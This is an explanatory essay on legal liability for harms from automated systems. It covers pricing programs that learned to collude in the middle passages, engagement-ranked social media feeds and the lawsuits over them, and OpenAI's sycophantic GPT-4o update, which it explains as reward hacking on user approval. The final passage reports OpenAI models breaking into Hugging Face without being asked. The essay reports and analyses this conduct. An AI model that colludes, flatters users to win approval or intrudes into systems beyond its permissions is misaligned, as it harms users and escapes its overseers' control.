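The main American law against price-fixing, section 1 of the Sherman Act, prohibits a "contract, combination … or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. A violation of European law similarly requires an agreement or a concerted practice. Firms that watch one another and independently keep their prices high have not normally broken either law. Competition authorities have tolerated this partly because they thought people would find it very hard to keep prices high without talking. Calvano and colleagues' programs did so without communicating and left no trace of an agreement.

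Borrowing the rules from the Singapore case would not help courts much. The programmers asked for profit, which is lawful, and may not have known that the programs would learn to punish price cuts. A reasonable trader who saw the resulting price would think it only a bit high.

The US Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair methods of competition even without an agreement between firms. But in 1984 a federal appeals court rejected its case against four makers of petrol additives that had independently adopted similar pricing practices. The court required some sign of oppressive conduct, such as an intent to harm competition or the lack of a legitimate business reason. A firm that installs a pricing program to save staff time has a legitimate reason.

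Ignorance is becoming a weaker moral excuse, since anyone who buys pricing software today can read that programs rewarded for profit may learn to collude. Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, warned companies in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance" (quoted by Fish and colleagues). But he was describing what a serious compliance programme requires, and a company can fail to understand its software without having made any agreement with a competitor.

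Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could demand firms' pricing programs and test them in simulated markets, which they could never do with human managers. The idea is sensible but would be difficult to carry out, because their own experiment shows that a program that colludes with its usual rival may price competitively against an unfamiliar one. Investigators would therefore need every firm's program, and probably the programs' histories.

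### RealPage and shared data

Courts have an easier task when competitors use the same software and feed it their private information. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. Starting in late 2022, renters brought a series of class actions against RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and managers, alleging that the software had helped landlords collude (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). A federal court in Tennessee approved the settlements in October 2026. The fund totals $359,925,000, according to the official settlement website (Angeion Group, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*). It covers people who paid rent on homes in properties licensed to use the software at any time from 18 October 2018 to 21 November 2025. The settling companies agreed to change their business practices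 but deny wrongdoing, and the court never decided whether they had broken the law.

The Justice Department and several states had brought their own case in 2024. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage agreed to stop using competitors' private data to recommend current rents, and to train its models on that data only once it was at least a year old. It paid no penalty and admitted nothing. In 2026 the states told the court that the federal deal did not resolve their claims (Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). One landlord, LivCor, agreed to pay nine states $7 million in penalties (Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*).

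The lawsuits challenged landlords for giving RealPage confidential information about their rents and leases, and RealPage for using it to advise their competitors. Because people had made these decisions, the plaintiffs did not need to show what an algorithm had intended or learned. The legal complaint would have been much the same if rival landlords had given the same figures to a human consultant who then advised them all on rents. In an article for competition lawyers, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues argue more generally that software which merely helps firms to collude raises no new legal issue.

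New state laws mostly follow this approach. New York's, in force since December 2025, targets software that collects information, public or private, from two or more residential landlords and uses it to recommend rents. A landlord who knowingly or recklessly sets rents based on such recommendations can be treated as having agreed not to compete. Recklessness is easier to prove than a deliberate plan, so a landlord gains less by not asking how the software works.

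California's law, in force since January 2026, applies to all industries. It defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any method, used by two or more people, that relies on competitors' data to influence prices. Using one as part of a conspiracy is illegal, and so is coercing someone into adopting the price it recommends. The law also makes it easier to bring a case to trial, because claimants' initial filings no longer have to include facts that tend to rule out independent action.

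Two shops with separately built learning programs would probably fall outside both laws. If they instead consulted the same chatbot about each other's advertised prices, they might well be using a common pricing algorithm as California defines it. Even then, their customers would have nobody to sue if neither shop had agreed to anything or coerced anyone.

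## Social media feeds built to maximise engagement: the law of defective design

Young people who blame Instagram or YouTube for their depression have a better chance in court than customers overcharged by pricing software, because American law lets people sue over careless design without proving that anyone made an agreement or meant to hurt them. In one such case, in March 2026, a Los Angeles jury awarded a young woman $6 million.

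### How a feed ranks posts

A social media company has thousands of posts it could show a user at any moment. Its software predicts how the user would respond to each one. Companies call these responses engagement, which includes likes, comments, shares and time spent watching. The software multiplies each prediction by a weight the company has chosen, adds up the results, and puts the post with the highest total first. In 2023 Twitter published the weights in its formula. A predicted like added half a point and a predicted reply added 13.5, while a predicted report to the moderators subtracted 369.

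A simplified score might be:

score = 1 × P(like) + 5 × P(comment) + 2 × T

P is the probability of each response and T is the number of minutes the software predicts the user will spend on the post. Suppose a 14-year-old girl opens the app at bedtime, and the software has two posts to choose from.

| Post | P(like) | P(comment) | T | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.40 + 0.50 + 0.20 = 1.10 |
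| A dieting video | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.9 | 0.05 + 0.15 + 1.80 = 2.00 |

The software ranks the dieting video first, although she is eight times as likely to like the photo. If she watches the video to the end, the software will probably predict a longer watch time for the next dieting video and so rank it higher.

The score leaves out a user's sleep and mood, and better predictions would only make the feed better at keeping her awake. Young users allege that the feeds cause compulsive use that damages their mental health, which is the harm one would expect if the score works. As with the pricing programs, the objective is misspecified only from the point of view of people outside the company, here the users and their parents.

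Company staff choose the weights and can change them. Documents that former Facebook employee Frances Haugen leaked in 2021 show that Facebook once gave an angry-face reaction five times the weight of a like. In 2020 it cut that weight to zero. According to the documents, users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and were as active as before.

### Three kinds of defect

American law recognises three kinds of defect in a product. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, academics and lawyers, set out influential definitions in 1998:

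- **Manufacturing defect:** the product departs from its intended design, however careful the maker was.
- **Design defect:** the maker could have reduced a foreseeable risk by adopting a reasonable alternative design, and the product is not reasonably safe without it.
- **Failure to warn:** reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced a foreseeable risk, and the product is not reasonably safe without them.

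Suppose a server error multiplied the weight on viewing time by ten for one user in every thousand. If a feed counts as a product, those users could claim a manufacturing defect, because their feeds departed from the design. The 14-year-old could not, because her feed ranked the two posts exactly as the company's specification required. She would have to argue that the specification itself was unsafe, or that the company should have warned her about it. The company could not answer a design claim merely by showing that the feed worked as designed.

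California courts have two tests for a design defect, and since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978) a claimant can win on either. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. This test works well for a car that catches fire while parked but badly for a feed, because few people know how the weight a feed gives to viewing time affects a teenager's risk of depression. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court confined the test to cases that jurors can judge from everyday experience. Perversely, the test also becomes harder to meet as parents hear more about how hard feeds are to put down, because they are less able to say that it surprised them.

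The risk-utility test compares the dangers of a design with its benefits. Jurors consider how likely and serious the harm is, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what users would have lost. In many states the claimant must identify a reasonable alternative design. In California, once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the benefits outweighed the risks.

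An alternative design could simply cut the weight on viewing time from 2 to 0.5. The photo would then score 0.95 and the dieting video 0.65, so the photo would come first. The company might reply that many users enjoy long videos and would move to a competitor if their feeds became duller. The jury would have to decide how much this drawback mattered.

### What a careful company would spend

A claimant can also sue for negligence, which concerns the company's conduct more than the product. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the man who should have been looking after it was ashore. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on three quantities. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if:

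B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. Unlike Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure of blame, Hand's formula accounts for how bad the harm would be.

Imagine a platform with a million teenage users. Cutting the weight on viewing time makes them spend less time on the app, which costs $10 per teenager in advertising each year, or $10 million. Testing and maintaining the change costs another $1 million, so B is $11 million. Suppose that the share of teenagers who become seriously depressed each year because of the feed falls from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent, and that each case does $40,000 of harm. P should be the reduction in risk, not the whole risk, because the change would not prevent every case. A reduction of 0.1 percentage points spares 1,000 teenagers:

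P × L = 0.001 × 1,000,000 × $40,000 = $40 million

This is more than $11 million, so the company was negligent to keep the old weight. But if the change spared only 100 teenagers, it would prevent $4 million of harm and the company would not have been negligent. The harm prevented reaches $11 million at 275 teenagers in a million. No study of teenage depression is likely to be precise enough to show whether the number for a real platform is above or below that.

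Counting the lost advertising as a cost is also open to dispute. If teenagers spent those minutes on the app because they could not stop, the company would be treating its income from the harm as a reason not to prevent it. Without the lost advertising, B is $1 million, and the change is worth making if it spares more than 25 teenagers in a million. L matters just as much. The Los Angeles jury put the first plaintiff's loss at $3 million. If every case were that bad, which is unlikely, sparing four teenagers would justify the change even with the lost advertising included.

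Jurors normally decide what a reasonably careful company would have done, without doing this arithmetic. The lawyers still argue about much the same quantities.

### The Los Angeles verdict

The plaintiff in the first trial was a 20-year-old woman, known in court as K.G.M. or Kaley, who said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. She sued Instagram's owner Meta, YouTube's owner Google, TikTok and Snap. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial for undisclosed sums, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Her lawyers focused on features such as autoplay, which they argued made people stay on the platforms longer and less intentionally. In February her lead lawyer told the jury that the companies had built "addiction machines", while the defence blamed a troubled home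 (Daily Journal's *Meta, Google face first jury trial over social media addiction claims* (2026)).

The jurors deliberated for nine days. On 25 March they decided that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in designing or operating their platforms, and that each company's negligence was a substantial factor in harming her, Huamani and Ortutay (2026) reported. They also found that the companies had failed to warn users of the dangers. MLex, citing her lawyers, reported that the vote was ten to two. A civil verdict in California needs the agreement of nine of the twelve jurors.

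The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and assigned 70 per cent of each to Meta. That left Meta owing $4.2 million and YouTube $1.8 million (Good Morning America's *Jury decides YouTube, Meta should pay $6 million in damages* (2026)). Meta took in about $4.2 million every eleven minutes in 2025. The punitive award is stronger evidence of blame than the compensation, because California allows punitive damages only when a defendant has acted with malice, oppression or fraud.

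The jurors in the 2026 trial of Meta and Google answered questions about negligence and failure to warn. They did not find that Instagram or YouTube had a design defect under strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) therefore went a little too far in describing the apps as defective products.

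### What Meta knew

A design can be negligent only if the company could have foreseen the danger, and there is strong evidence that Meta could have. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal published internal research from Instagram, including a slide that read "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". Meta replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues. The girls were also reporting their own impressions, which are weak evidence that Instagram caused the harm, but the slide still gave Meta good reason to investigate.

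School districts suing Meta described one of the company's experiments in a court filing that became public in November 2025. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta then ended the project, and said it did so because the method was flawed. That objection has some merit, since people who know they have given up Facebook may expect to feel better, and a week is a short time. It would be more persuasive if Meta had followed up with a better experiment.

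Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, testified when several states took Meta to trial in Oakland in August 2026. He said Meta focused on how often and for how long people used its products, even at the expense of their mental well-being, because it earns nothing from people who put its products down (Ortutay and Chan, 2026). He also testified that Meta's internal studies had found young users having harmful experiences at much higher rates than the company admitted publicly (OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026)). Béjar is a longstanding critic of Meta, and the jury did not decide whether to believe him because Meta settled in the trial's second week.

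Ofqual warned ministers about its formula before pupils got their grades. If Béjar is right, Meta's staff gave similar warnings, but the company kept the most serious ones from the people at risk.

### The states' cases

New Mexico based its case on what Meta had told the public. The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had made false or misleading statements and had taken unfair advantage of children's inexperience. Fortune (2026) reported that the jurors counted thousands of violations of the state's consumer protection law, for a total penalty of $375 million. They considered specific statements about safety by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram (PBS). The state could win without showing that the feed was defective, since a company can mislead people about a reasonable design.

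In August the judge, Bryan Biedscheid, ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, mostly for treatment services for young people (Associated Press' *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026)). He also limited under-18s in the state to 90 hours a month on Meta's platforms, or about three hours a day (The Journal's *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026)).

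In the Oakland trial, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey accused Meta of deliberately designing addictive features and hiding the danger. On 26 August Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion over ten years to settle with 48 states, without admitting wrongdoing. The annual payments come to less than 1 per cent of Meta's 2025 revenue. The settlement, which needed the court's approval, also requires Meta to cap the time children spend on its apps, stop push notifications during school hours, limit "like" counts and accept an independent auditor. New Mexico already had its own judgment, and Florida's attorney general refused to join because he thought the terms too lenient.

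Meta will release about 30 per cent of the money only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar protections and pay the same amount between them. This condition is convenient for Meta, but it also reflects a real difficulty, because a company that makes its feed less absorbing may lose teenagers to a competitor that does not. That would hurt the company without making the teenagers any safer.

As Ortutay and Chan describe the terms, Meta must limit how long children use the feed and control some of its content, but it does not have to stop ranking posts by engagement. Unless the content controls removed the dieting video, the 14-year-old might still see it first, before reaching her time limit.

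### The companies' defences

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. The companies argue that ranking posts is part of publishing them. In November 2023 Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge in Oakland who oversees many of the cases, ruled on the disputed features one by one. She let families sue over features such as weak parental controls, but not over the design of algorithms that promote addictive engagement. They could still argue that the companies should have warned users about those algorithms. In her court, then, the 14-year-old could have challenged the company's failure to warn about the weight on viewing time, but not the weight itself.

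Schrager, a reporter for the legal newspaper the Daily Journal, wrote that Gonzalez Rogers planned to tell jurors not to hold the companies liable for content on their platforms. That instruction is hard to apply to a feed. A girl may stay up until 2 a.m. because the feed never ends or because of the videos in it, and the engagement score combines both effects.

Meta appealed before the Oakland trial, but on 10 August the federal appeals court for the western states ruled that it had no jurisdiction yet, because section 230 can be a defence to liability but does not protect a company from being sued (Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*). About 2,400 lawsuits could therefore go ahead without a ruling on whether section 230 covers them (Stanciuc 2026, *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*).

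Appeals courts elsewhere disagree about whether platforms can be sued over how their algorithms rank and recommend posts. In 2024 one allowed a mother to sue TikTok for recommending a video of a choking "challenge" to her ten-year-old daughter, who died attempting it. The court regarded the recommendation as TikTok's own expression, not a user's. In 2025 another rejected a lawsuit claiming that Facebook's algorithm had helped to radicalise the man who murdered nine people at a church in Charleston. It reasoned that ranking users' posts was part of publishing them.

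If ranking is the company's own expression, the company loses the protection of section 230 but may gain that of the First Amendment. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the US Supreme Court held that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges posts according to its own standards. The court expressly left open whether the same is true of feeds that respond only to how users behave. A score made up of predicted likes, comments and time spent fits that description closely, so a company that defends its ranking as speech may have to show that it ranks posts by more than engagement. Gonzalez Rogers and Carolyn Kuhl, the state judge in Los Angeles, both rejected most of the free-speech arguments at an early stage.

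The companies' best defence is that something else caused the plaintiff's illness. Luciano-Adams (2026) reports in *Social Media’s Addictive Features on Trial* that some of their executives testified that clinical addiction to social media does not exist. The scientific evidence is mixed. In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that research did not show social media changing adolescents' health across the population. But the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues estimated from an experiment with American adults that self-control problems account for 31 per cent of social media use. People can use these apps more than they want to, whether or not doctors would call it addiction, but it is harder to show that this makes teenagers depressed.

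A small average effect could still include severe harm to a few people, and a plaintiff needs to prove only her own case. Kaley's jury did not have to find that social media was the only or main cause of her illness. The next plaintiff, a boy known as R.K.C., had much weaker evidence against Meta. He dropped his claim against the company in July, days before jury selection and without payment. Meta said he had averaged less than ten minutes a day on Facebook and Instagram (Daily Journal's *Florida minor drops Meta claims days before bellwether trial*). Google, TikTok and Snap had already settled with him confidentially.

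Strict liability traditionally applies to goods such as cars and ladders, and the companies say that a feed is a service. In 2023 Judge Kuhl agreed that their platforms were not products for this purpose and dismissed the strict-liability claims. She allowed the negligence claims to continue because people who provide services must also take reasonable care. Judge Gonzalez Rogers instead compared each feature with a physical product and let some product claims proceed. YouTube has also argued that it is a video-streaming platform and not social media, but a jury can still consider whether autoplay is reasonably safe for children.

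Chatbot makers face the same dispute over whether they sell a product. The European Union has settled it with legislation that treats software as a product.

### Appeals and open questions

Kuhl refused in June to overturn the $6 million verdict (MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026)). Meta and YouTube filed notices of appeal in July, and Meta has said it will also appeal against the New Mexico verdict. The Los Angeles appeals were still pending on 28 October, when jury selection began in a trial of two teenage girls' claims against Meta and Snap. Meta argued that one of the girls had used TikTok far more than Instagram or Facebook (ABC News' *Jury selection set to begin in Los Angeles* (2026)). California appeals commonly take more than a year, so a ruling on the appeals in Kaley's case is unlikely before 2027. Kuhl has scheduled two more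 trials for 2027 (Daily Journal).

The appeal judges may decide whether section 230 or the First Amendment protects the design of a feed, a question a jury cannot settle. They could uphold the verdict without deciding whether a feed is a product, because negligence does not depend on that.

The verdict also did not establish which part of the design was unreasonable. The jurors considered the design or operation of each platform as a whole, and did not have to agree on whether autoplay, notifications or the ranking was at fault. An Instagram engineer trying to comply with the verdict could not tell from it whether to lower the weight on viewing time, switch off autoplay or add a warning.

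## ChatGPT's flattering update of 2025: a reward signal and the lawsuits that followed

Social media companies rank posts written by other people, whereas a chatbot's developer can train it to write whatever users approve of. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them so readily that the company withdrew it within a week. OpenAI published two accounts of how this happened. Lawyers for people who died or became ill after long conversations with ChatGPT accuse the company of building the same tendency into GPT-4o from the start.

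### How approval can reward flattery

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company turns a text-predicting model into a chatbot. Staff first train it on examples of ideal replies. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the training system rates each of the model's replies using several reward signals. These measure whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour), and whether users like it. OpenAI decides how much each signal counts.

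Suppose a man asks whether he should leave his job to sell a product that hardly anyone seems to want. On the main signal, which measures accuracy and helpfulness, a candid reply scores 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5. But 90 per cent of users would give the flattering reply a thumbs-up, and only 30 per cent would give the candid reply one. Suppose OpenAI then makes two changes to the training, each moving a fifth of the total weight from the main signal to user approval.

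| Changes made | Weight on main signal | Weight on approval | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| One | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.66 |

The candid reply still scores higher after either change alone, but the flattering reply scores higher after both, so training pushes the model towards it. The flattering reply moves ahead once approval carries more than a third of the weight. These figures are invented because OpenAI has not published its weights. Each of the company's changes had looked beneficial, but it suspects that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

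This behaviour is usually called sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as a model exploiting quirks in the people who judge it, so that its answers look better without being better. It is a form of reward hacking in which the score is a person's opinion. One such quirk is that people press the thumbs-up button straight after reading a reply, while the man with the doubtful product may need a year to find out whether the advice was any good. People also reward agreement on many subjects, so a model can learn to agree in harmless conversations and then do the same in dangerous ones.

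### The April update

The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies, along with changes involving fresher data and the model's memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI had a sensible reason to use the ratings, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual checks. The model generally did well on automated tests of mathematics, coding and conversation. The safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users, though they also covered questions about suicide and health. OpenAI then gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. None of these tests specifically measured sycophancy.

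The trial with users was unlikely to reveal the problem. OpenAI judged the results partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it had just added to the reward, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well. The good result was therefore weak confirmation, like the matching reports from the Patriot batteries, which had all misread the same aircraft.

The only warning came from experienced staff who talked to each new model before launch. Some of them said this model's behaviour felt slightly off and were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly raised sycophancy. OpenAI had to weigh a few people's unease against good test results, and it released the model.

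OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model in every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

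### Where OpenAI placed the fault

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the reward, saying the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The longer account of 2 May also blamed a gap in the testing and the decision to launch, which it called "the wrong call". Different people choose reward signals, design tests and approve launches, but OpenAI wrote "we" throughout and did not identify who had done any of these things.

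The reward choice is the easiest to forgive, because each change had looked like an improvement. The launch decision looks worse, since OpenAI overrode its own testers, but their warning was much vaguer than the one Ofqual gave ministers about outstanding pupils in weak schools. The lack of a test for flattery is hardest to excuse. OpenAI had already discouraged sycophancy in its Model Spec, its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while", and some of its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. A test would have cost very little compared with training the model, and OpenAI started adding such tests to its release process after it withdrew the update.

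Most of the remedies in the second account also concern testing and launches. OpenAI promised to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a release even when the numbers looked good, and to give its testers' impressions more weight. It did not say what would happen to the thumbs-up signal, although in the first account it had promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The reward could still produce a flattering model, even if better tests kept that model from reaching the public.

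### What the accounts are worth

Willison (2025), in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, a post on his technology blog, called OpenAI's first account "relatively thin" but found it more notable that the company had published one at all. He described the behaviour as a "bug", which implies a malfunction. According to OpenAI's later explanation, the training worked, but the reward favoured the wrong replies.

Within days, OpenAI gave the public a fuller explanation than most companies do, which provided some of what Porter and colleagues call answerability. But it chose not to publish the weights on its reward signals or the number of testers who objected, so outsiders could not check its view that user feedback had "likely" amplified the flattery.

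A company's honest explanation of a mistake can also be used as evidence against it. California law bars plaintiffs from using a company's later precautions to prove negligence, so that companies are not discouraged from fixing problems. However, the state's Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that this rule does not apply to strict-liability claims. The rule also probably would not cover OpenAI's statements about what it knew and tested before the launch, because those describe the mistake rather than the repair.

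The accounts would be most useful to someone harmed during the few days when the update was live. For people harmed by other versions, they could help or hurt a claim. If OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process in April 2025, it presumably had none when it released GPT-4o in May 2024. But its remark that the main signal had been keeping sycophancy in check suggests that earlier versions were safer. The accounts also leave unclear how much approval had shaped those versions. The second presents the thumbs-up signal as an addition, while the first describes learning from such ratings as part of OpenAI's normal training. Plaintiffs would need the training records to settle this.

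### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025, nearly two weeks before OpenAI released the flattering update, so the update cannot have contributed to his death. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August over GPT-4o as it was before the update.

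In their *First Amended Complaint*, filed in October 2025, the Raines allege that ChatGPT became their son's closest confidant, validated his suicidal thoughts, drew him away from his family and gave him information about methods. They contend that it was "functioning exactly as designed". They object to design features including its memory for personal details, human-like manner, sycophancy and tendency to prolong conversations. They bring claims for design defect and failure to warn, under both strict liability and negligence.

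The Raines' most specific allegations concern written instructions, not the reward. They say ChatGPT originally refused to discuss self-harm. They allege that on 8 May 2024 OpenAI replaced that rule with an instruction to give users space to feel heard, never "change or quit the conversation", and not encourage self-harm. In February 2025, OpenAI allegedly removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care instead. The Raines say their son's use then grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April.

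If the Raines can prove this, they will have shown that someone wrote down a misspecified objective in words, which is easier to trace to the people responsible than the effect of one reward signal among many. OpenAI's motive is harder to establish. The Raines allege that it wanted more engagement, but a developer might also worry that a flat refusal would leave a suicidal person feeling rejected. Their son's increased use could have resulted from his worsening state as well as from the new instruction.

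*News Alert* (2025), a press notice about the amended complaint, said the Raines' theory had changed from "reckless indifference to intentional misconduct". The difference can matter in a suicide case. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court held that a negligent defendant is not liable if the person who died understood the act and could have controlled the impulse. But a defendant who intended to cause serious mental distress can be liable if the distress was a substantial factor in the death. Proof that OpenAI deliberately removed a safeguard would not by itself show that it intended to cause anyone distress.

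OpenAI answered in November 2025, calling the death a tragedy but arguing that ChatGPT had not caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI said Adam had told the chatbot that he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The company also blamed his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT, as quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. It pointed out that its terms of use prohibited asking for advice about self-harm and told users not to rely on ChatGPT as their only source of facts.

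The misuse defence is weak. OpenAI said in its account of 2 May that it tests its models on questions about suicide, so it plainly expected some users to raise the subject. Its terms of use do not help much either, because California's Supreme Court decided in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963) that manufacturers cannot use contract terms to set the limits of their own responsibility for defective products. A warning that ChatGPT can get facts wrong also has little bearing on a complaint about emotional dependence.

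Causation is OpenAI's best defence, because Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts could mean that he would have died anyway. But as in the social media cases, the Raines do not have to prove that the product was the only cause. The 100 referrals show that a safeguard was working, but also that the system repeatedly detected signs of danger, and the Raines will ask why the conversations continued.

Seven more suits followed in November 2025. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) reports the plaintiffs' claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic". Four of the suits concern people who died between June and August 2025, after OpenAI had withdrawn the April update. In a later case, Jane Doe's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) alleges that "OpenAI designed GPT-4o to never say no." Doe will have to prove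 this about the version she complains of, and the April update is at most indirect evidence of how that version was designed.

In February 2026 a judge joined twelve cases into one proceeding in San Francisco, which OpenAI supported and the Raines opposed. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order re* (2026) also paused the cases until a trial judge was in place. In August the trial judge, Ethan Schulman, appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers (MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026)). As of December 2026 no jury has decided whether ChatGPT was defective or whether it contributed to Adam Raine's death.

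### Garcia v. Character Technologies

OpenAI also disputes that ChatGPT is a product. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that OpenAI calls ChatGPT a software-based service in its court filings. A federal judge in Florida had already considered whether another company's chatbot was a product.

Character.AI is an app in which users talk to invented characters. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son Sewell used it heavily before he died by suicide in February 2024. Garcia sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, as well as the company's founders and Google. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway ruled that most of her claims could go ahead. Conway treated the app as a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from the ideas and expressions in it. The judge dismissed a claim that the companies had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

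The companies had argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. According to Futurism, Conway replied that they "fail to articulate" why words strung together by a language model are speech. She was deciding only whether the case could proceed, and she found the companies' argument inadequate at that stage. The Tech Justice Law Project, which represented Garcia, overstated the ruling when it summarised it as a decision that the output is not protected speech.

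Her distinction between the app and its ideas is hard to apply to flattery. A missing age check is clearly part of an app's design, but sycophancy reaches the user as sentences, which a company can call expression. But OpenAI set the reward before the model wrote those sentences, so a plaintiff can criticise that choice without asking a court to condemn a particular sentence. This argument is better than the one against social media feeds, where other people wrote the posts.

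In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. No jury decided whether the app was defective, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling, which does not bind the judges in California.

### From a reward to a particular death

If the plaintiffs prove that OpenAI rewarded approval and that this made GPT-4o more sycophantic, they will have shown that the company created a risk. To connect the reward to a death, they would also have to show that it affected the version the person used, that it changed what the chatbot wrote to that person, and that those replies contributed to the death.

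Chatbots offer one kind of evidence that few other products can. If OpenAI has kept or can rebuild the relevant models, experts could take a real conversation up to a critical message and have two versions answer it many times, one trained with the approval signal and one without. Suppose the first gives a harmful reply 40 times in 100 and the second 10 times. If the signal never prevents a harmful reply, the probability that it was responsible for any given one is:

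(40 − 10) ÷ 40 = 75%

Civil courts usually ask whether something is more likely than not, so this would be enough to link the signal to the reply. If the second version gave 25 harmful replies, the figure would fall to 37.5 per cent, and the link would fail even though the signal clearly made the model worse. The test is also weaker for long conversations, because the person might never have written the critical message if the replies had been more candid from the beginning. The calculation also leaves out the hardest part of these cases, which is what the reply did to someone who may already have been very ill.

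Two lawsuits show how specific the proof has to be. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. The two estates sued OpenAI separately, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his delusions. In March 2026 OpenAI asked a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the case over Soelberg's death because of the state case over his mother's. Seeborg refused in April, reasoning that whether the model caused her death is "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it caused his, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He did not rule on whether the model was defective. If one man's conversations can raise two separate questions of causation, a general finding about GPT-4o's training could not settle all the coordinated cases.

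OpenAI can still deserve blame for taking a risk, even if no one can prove that the risk led to a death. It released the April update without testing for a problem its staff had been discussing, which was careless even if no user was harmed. Blaming OpenAI for Adam Raine's death would require evidence about the earlier version, the instructions OpenAI gave it, and how they affected him.

State governments have avoided much of this difficulty by suing over misleading claims. They can try to show that a company misled the public, as New Mexico did with Meta, without proving what caused a particular death. On 14 October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI, chiefly for making unfounded claims that its products were safe. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the states treat sycophancy as evidence that the company was trying to manipulate users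 and make them dependent.

The April update is poor evidence of deliberate manipulation. A company trying to keep users dependent on its product would be unlikely to withdraw a model they had liked in its own trial, although by then the flattery had become publicly embarrassing. The update is better evidence against the claim of safety, because OpenAI admitted that it had released the model without specifically testing for the flattery that later forced its withdrawal.

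## The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in 2026

Nobody disputes that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform developers use to share AI models and data, whereas the families suing over ChatGPT have to prove that OpenAI's model contributed to a death. People disagree about what OpenAI should be held responsible for, because the break-in would be a crime if a person had done it, but nobody at the company asked for it.

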